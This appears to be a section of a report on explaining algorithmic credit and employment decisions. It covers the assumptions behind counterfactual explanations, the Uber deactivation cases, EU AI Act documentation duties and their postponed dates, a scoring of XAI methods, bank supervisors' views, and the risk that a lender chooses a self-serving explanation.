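Counterfactuals and principal reasons both select only a few factors. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) argues that such explanations depend on assumptions that often fail.

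One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that changing a factor corresponds to something a person can do. An applicant who needs a higher income might change jobs, but this would also shorten their time with their current employer, which could lower their score. Another assumption is that statistics can show which changes are easy. Wachter and colleagues' distance formula treats a £5,000 rise in income as small if incomes commonly differ by that much, although a particular applicant might be unable to get such a rise.

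These explanations also assume that a factor matters only to the decision in question, but someone who saves to satisfy the bank may have to put off dental treatment. Finally, they assume that the model will stay the same, that increasing a favorable factor never lowers a person's chances, and that the only possible outcomes are yes and no. An Explanation Card could warn people about some of these problems, but it wouldn't show what they would have to give up elsewhere in their lives to follow the advice.

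Most of these objections concern getting a better result next time, so they matter less when someone challenges a mistake. If the late payments attributed to Alex are someone else's, Alex only needs to know which records to dispute and doesn't have to earn or save anything.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan also object that the lender chooses what to highlight, an objection that applies equally to challenges. Suppose that either removing the late payments or changing the postcode would have led to an approval. The bank could truthfully mention the payments, which Alex might be unable to dispute, and leave out the postcode, which might be evidence of discrimination. It could follow the CJEU's suggestion about variations in the data and still withhold the best ground for a challenge.

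To choose the most useful factors for each applicant, a bank would need to know more about their life, which many people would find intrusive. If it gave everyone a long list of counterfactuals instead, outsiders might be able to reconstruct the model. A regulator could reduce the problem by checking how the bank selects its reasons, or by requiring it to disclose every factor that lowered the score by more than a set number of points.

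### From an explanation to a corrected decision

An explanation is only one step in a successful challenge. Consider 1,000 people whom a lender wrongly refuses because of errors in their files. The number who get the decision corrected is

1,000 × k × n × c × r

where k is the share who know they can challenge the decision, n is the share of those who notice the error, c is the share of those who then complain, and r is the share of complaints that succeed.

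*Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (PPC Land, 2026) reports on a survey for the Dutch data protection authority, in which nearly two in five people did not know of their right to human intervention. That would make k about 0.6. If we invent values of 0.5 for n and c and 0.8 for r, 120 people would get a correction. A better explanation that raised n to 0.8 would increase this to 192. If the lender instead kept the old explanation but told everyone about their right, raising k to 1, the number would be 200.

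The real figures could be quite different, but the calculation shows why asking whether people understand a letter isn't enough. It also shows why the overall share of complaints against a lender that succeed would be hard to interpret, since a low share could mean either that the lender rarely makes mistakes or that its reviewers rarely admit them.

The known cases suggest that even people who win may gain little. OQ complained to the German regulator in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the CJEU's ruling. CK, who was refused a phone contract costing €10 a month, won her first judgment in October 2019, but the agency sent her nothing more, and the CJEU did not rule until February 2025. By then she had established her right to an explanation, but neither court had ordered the operator to give her the contract.

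An Amsterdam court ordered Uber to explain how it used automation in the decisions to dismiss two drivers, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group, had brought the case in support of a drivers' union. Uber refused to explain, citing trade secrets, and the court ordered it to pay the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it refused, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*. The penalties were for failing to explain, so they do not show that the drivers were able to prove the dismissals wrong.

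A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020, a French human rights association complained to the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority found that, without human intervention, Uber's software had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low ratings. The drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were blocked.

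According to Sterling in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and plans to appeal. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

The authority also criticised Uber for not informing drivers adequately, but a clear explanation would not have made a prohibited decision lawful. The case supports Edwards and Veale's argument that people need regulators and organisations to act for them, since a single driver would have struggled to show how the software treated everyone else. The case took six years, and the drivers do not receive the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them request their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

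## What explanations give regulators and auditors

Regulators and auditors usually look at how a system treats people in general, as the Dutch authority did with Uber, so they need different explanations than an applicant does.

### Looking across many decisions

Suppose 500 loan applicants from one neighbourhood and 500 from elsewhere each have three late payments, and their files differ only in postcode. The bank refuses 400 people in the first group and 250 in the second. All 650 refusal letters truthfully say that late payments lowered the applicant's score. The difference in refusal rates appears only when someone compares the refusals with the 350 approvals, which refused applicants cannot see.

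A regulator can ask for those files and can also demand records that would mean little to Alex, such as test results or the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold. Alex needs a few plain sentences soon after the refusal, but a regulator's expert may spend weeks studying a technical document.

Regulators have to consider who wrote the explanation. A bank under investigation for discrimination has a reason to choose the account that makes it look best. Customers face the same problem but have few ways to check the explanation, whereas a regulator can compare it with the bank's records or test the system.

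### What Articles 11 to 14 require

Because credit scoring counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, four of the Act's articles would govern what the provider and the bank had to document, record and explain to people other than Alex if the bank operated in the EU. (Article 86 covers explanations for affected people.)

| Article | What it requires | Who mainly uses it | Kind of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
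| 11 | Technical documentation, before the system goes on the market | Authorities and outside assessors | Global and ex ante: how the system works, how well, and why its developers built it that way |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events while the system runs | The provider, the deployer and authorities | None by itself, but the logs supply evidence for explaining single outputs afterwards |
| 13 | Instructions for use, and enough transparency to interpret the outputs | The deployer | Mostly global, with guidance on reading single outputs |
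| 14 | A design that allows people to oversee the system | The overseer | Local, for the case under review, plus a global account of the system's limits |

The Article 11 file comes closest to what a regulator needs, because it describes the system's general logic and main design choices. But the provider writes it, and in Alex's case the bank chose the threshold of 750, so even a complete file on the scoring model might contain nothing about why the bank refuses people who score 715.

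Article 12 concerns the logging of events that help people identify risks and monitor the system. This covers less information than the provenance record that Huynh and colleagues designed. For example, a log could show when the system scored Alex but not which lender had reported the late payments.

The Act doesn't clearly require any XAI technique. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) examined similar wording in the draft of Article 13 and concluded that it required enough transparency to interpret an output, which need not mean an explanation in the computer science sense. Article 14 requires more than an explanation, since the overseer must also be able to override the system and stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much.

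### The postponed dates

These four articles do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley. The technical standards for how providers should comply were not ready in time.

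Even after these dates, the rules will not cover a type of system that was already on the market when they started to apply, unless its design changes significantly. A bank that was using a scoring model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the documentation that Article 11 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

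### Scoring explanation methods against the Act

A provider that wants to use XAI techniques to meet these duties has to choose which ones to use. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) scores ten widely used methods against Articles 11, 13, 14 and 86.

A lawyer on the team first coded each duty by who receives the explanation, what it covers and when they receive it. The team then translated the duties into three properties:

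- Faithfulness: the explanation names only factors that influenced the output, misses none of them and covers the model's full reasoning.
- Robustness: small changes to the input leave the explanation much the same, and it is hard to manipulate.
- Complexity: the explanation has a suitable length and level of detail.

The team judged that all the duties require faithful and robust explanations but differ in how complex those explanations should be. Article 86 calls for a short explanation because an affected person must read it, while Article 11 calls for a detailed one. Articles 13 and 14 do not specify which. A method must also suit the coverage and timing of the duty, so a counterfactual about one applicant cannot serve as Article 11 documentation.

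Each property has parts, such as stability, and each method received a rating from 1 to 5 on every part. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers then revised all of them after checking the literature. For each required property p, the score is a weighted average:

w(p) = Σ λₛ × (rating on part s ÷ 5) / Σ λₛ

λₛ is 1 if part s is mandatory under the law, 0.75 if it is only preferable and 0.5 if it is partially required. A method's final score is the plain average of w(p) over the required properties. For Article 11, SHAP scores (5 + 5 + 3) ÷ 15 = 0.87 for faithfulness, (4 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.80 for robustness and 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60 for detail. Its final score is therefore 0.76.

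| Duty | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 11 | SHAP (0.76) | RuleSHAP (0.73) | Partial dependence plot (0.70) |
| Articles 13 and 14 | SHAP (0.84) | RuleSHAP (0.70) | Partial dependence plot (0.65) |
| Article 86 | SHAP (0.80) | Anchors (0.68) | RuleSHAP (0.67) |

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to find if-then rules that imitate the model. The formula scores LIME at 0.40 for Article 86, the lowest of any method that qualifies.

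The order of the methods below SHAP means little. Sovrano and colleagues changed the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction and found that the leading methods kept their ranks, but they didn't vary the ratings, which matter more. If Anchors had received 4 instead of 5 for brevity, it would have dropped from second place to fifth under Article 86. DiCE, a method that searches for counterfactuals, ties with RuleSHAP under that article, although the published ranking lists only RuleSHAP. The scale also inflates scores by giving a method 0.2 for a property it doesn't show at all.

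SHAP leads because it received top marks for including every factor that matters and no others. Those marks are hard to reconcile with Günther and colleagues' proof that SHAP values can be uninformative when the model is complex. The robustness rating covers slight changes to the input, but not the provider's choice of a different baseline. Sovrano and colleagues present the scores as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance. A provider could reasonably use them to draw up a shortlist, but a regulator would learn little from knowing that a bank had used the highest-scoring method.

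### Two standards documents

NIST published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs. These explanations should be understandable to their intended audience and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. Under the fourth principle, knowledge limits, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. A scoring model developed on people with long British credit histories should therefore flag a recent immigrant's application instead of scoring it.

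ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from two international standards organisations, describes methods of explanation and relates them to what various groups want to achieve at each stage of a system's life. A bank could use NIST's principles to check whether its explanations have an obvious gap, and the ISO/IEC document to look for a method that fills it. Neither document sets a threshold that an explanation must meet to pass an audit. NIST's third principle is close to what Sovrano and colleagues call faithfulness, but an auditor who applies it still has to decide how accurate an explanation needs to be.

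None of the three properties in the 2026 scoring corresponds to knowledge limits. This is unfortunate because a warning that the model has seen few cases like this one may be more useful to a supervisor or the bank's credit officer than another attribution.

### What bank supervisors accept

Bank supervisors worried about opaque models long before the AI Act. In 2001, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, warned that a bank's default estimates would not inspire confidence if they came from a "black box" its staff did not understand.

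In a 2025 paper published by the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed six sets of guidelines on managing model risk, from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. Only a couple mentioned explainability explicitly, but many of the others implied it. For example, they called for senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it, and for independent validators to check that its design was sound. Both are difficult with a deep neural network. Because complexity also raises a model's risk rating, the requirements for explanation were strictest for the models that are hardest to explain.

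Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a bank should justify choosing a complex model by comparing its performance with that of simpler ones. The bank should also use several explanation methods, because one may not be informative enough. They also suggest that if a model falls slightly short of the required standard but performs clearly and significantly better than simpler ones, the supervisor could allow it with safeguards, such as repeated stability tests, closer monitoring, more human oversight and an automatic cut-off for extreme conditions.

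If the results on FICO's data are typical, most lenders would find it hard to qualify for this exception in credit scoring, because the best black-box model was barely more accurate than a readable one. The exception could matter more in areas such as fraud detection if complex models have a larger advantage there.

Supervisors are more cautious about models that calculate a bank's regulatory capital, the money it must have available to absorb losses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting complex models to certain kinds of risk or setting a stricter floor on the result. If the standard formula requires €100 million of capital and the floor is 80%, the bank must have at least €80 million, however low the model's estimate. The floor limits the damage from a model that nobody understands, which supports the claim in the fifth view that other safeguards can sometimes substitute for an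 explanation.

The paper acknowledges that supervisors will need training to judge the explanations banks submit. They will also need to remember that a bank wants its model approved.

### Explanations from an interested party

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative from adversarial settings. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the tool to work, so the company has every reason to give the most helpful explanation it can. A bank that refuses a loan and an applicant who may accuse it of discrimination have opposed interests. Much XAI research assumes a cooperative setting, while legal debates about explanation mostly concern adversarial ones.

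An explanation helps someone contest a decision only if it is true. An explainer who gives false reasons may lose the trust of people they deal with repeatedly, but a bank that refuses someone once and never hears from them again has little reason to worry about losing their trust. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model usually has no single correct explanation against which the applicant or a regulator could check the bank's, so the bank can choose among many plausible ones.

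| What the bank can choose | What Bordt and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The explanation method | Four methods gave very different attributions for the same person's predicted income, although the model was the same |
| The counterfactual | On the German credit data, every applicant had more than 100 different counterfactuals |
| The model | On diabetes data, a linear model and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP values could differ even where they agreed |
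| The reference data | In a constructed example, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the attribution from one factor to another |

Without lying, a bank could run several respectable explanation methods, discard those that emphasise postcode and publish the one that emphasises late payments. A company can also produce explanations that hide what its model uses.

Bordt and colleagues compared SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier that was 96% accurate with explanations of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels. The two sets were hard to tell apart. An auditor could therefore receive a convincing explanation from a model that had learned nothing about the disease.

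The argument is mainly about post-hoc explanations of single decisions. Bordt and colleagues expect interpretable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. The argument also applies more strongly to claims that depend on the explanation method, such as "Late payments mattered most", than to counterfactuals. The bank's claim that Alex would have scored 756 without the late payments is either true or false of the model, although the bank can still choose which counterfactual to mention, even on an Explanation Card.

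### Testing the system directly

To check that an explanation matches the model, an examiner has to be able to run the model on chosen cases. Bordt and colleagues point out that an examiner who can do this no longer needs the explanation. A regulator examining a bank's model could submit 1,000 pairs of invented applications, each pair differing only in postcode, and count how often the result changed. It would learn more about discrimination this way than from any number of explanations the bank selected.

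An examiner who also had the source code and training data could rule out deliberate manipulation and retrain the model with other settings. These tests still would not show which of several plausible explanations was right, and the examiner may not have the time or money to run them.

Explanations still seem useful to a regulator that can query the model, although Bordt and colleagues call them useless in that case. If the regulator can run only a few tests, an explanation can suggest where to start. An explanation also commits the bank to a claim. If the bank says that postcode plays no part and the paired applications show otherwise, the regulator has evidence of a false statement as well as of a biased model. Testing the model cannot show whether a payment record belongs to Alex, so the regulator also needs the kind of records that advocates of reviewability want organisations to keep.

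EU law provides for some of this access. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) reports that the 2021 draft of the AI Act gave outside assessors full access to training and test data, and to source code on a reasoned request. But among stand-alone high-risk systems, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric ones, such as facial recognition, so the provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance. Under Article 74 of the final Act, authorities can later obtain the documentation and data, and also the source code if tests and audits have not established whether the system complies.

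The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for AI, the power to order companies "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The Office can also appoint independent experts and fine companies that supply misleading information. These fines partly answer Bordt and colleagues, because they give companies a reason to avoid false statements, though not selective ones. The power mainly covers systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models, and systems that are part of very large online platforms. National authorities remain primarily responsible for financial institutions, as Cooley notes, so they would normally investigate a bank like Alex's.

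An equality body that suspects discrimination could obtain the documentation through the authority that supervises the system. If the authority doesn't already have the documents the equality body needs, it must ask the provider or deployer for them. This could help people who have only their own refusal letters, provided that the documents exist.

### When the bank must explain and the provider has the evidence

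Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that owes an explanation often lacks the evidence for it. A loan decision, for example, may depend on the lender, a software company, a cloud service and the developer of the underlying model, each of which has only some of the records. The lender's logs often show the AI service's inputs and outputs, but may leave out the model's version and settings, any documents it retrieved, and the later steps that turned its output into a result.

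If the agency had updated its model in the four months between Alex's score and the officer's review, and the bank had logged only the score, the officer could not tell whether 715 was still the right figure. If the bank reran the application, it would be explaining a different model's output.

The amended AI Act deals with part of this problem. A company that supplies a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access it will give. If another company becomes the provider, for instance by substantially modifying the system, the original provider must give it documentation, details of known failures and access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Companies that break these rules can face fines.

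However, these rights belong to providers. A bank that only uses the agency's scoring model is a deployer, so it depends on the instructions it receives under Article 13 and any other terms it negotiated when it bought the service. A large bank may be able to insist on more, but a small lender probably has to accept the agency's standard contract.

The guidelines that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed differed on models from outside suppliers. The American guidance let banks rely more on benchmarks and on testing how outputs changed with inputs, and the Japanese guidance accepted validation based on the best information available. Under the United Arab Emirates' standards, a model the bank did not fully understand was not fit for purpose. This stricter rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to disclose more, since a secretive supplier would lose its customers. It could also leave small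 banks with few models to choose from.

A bank could reduce the problem by requiring, in its contract with the agency, a version number with every score, notice of each update, and the right to rerun past cases on the version that scored them. The agency would also have to keep its old models. If it had deleted the model that scored Alex, even a regulator with full legal access could test only its replacement.
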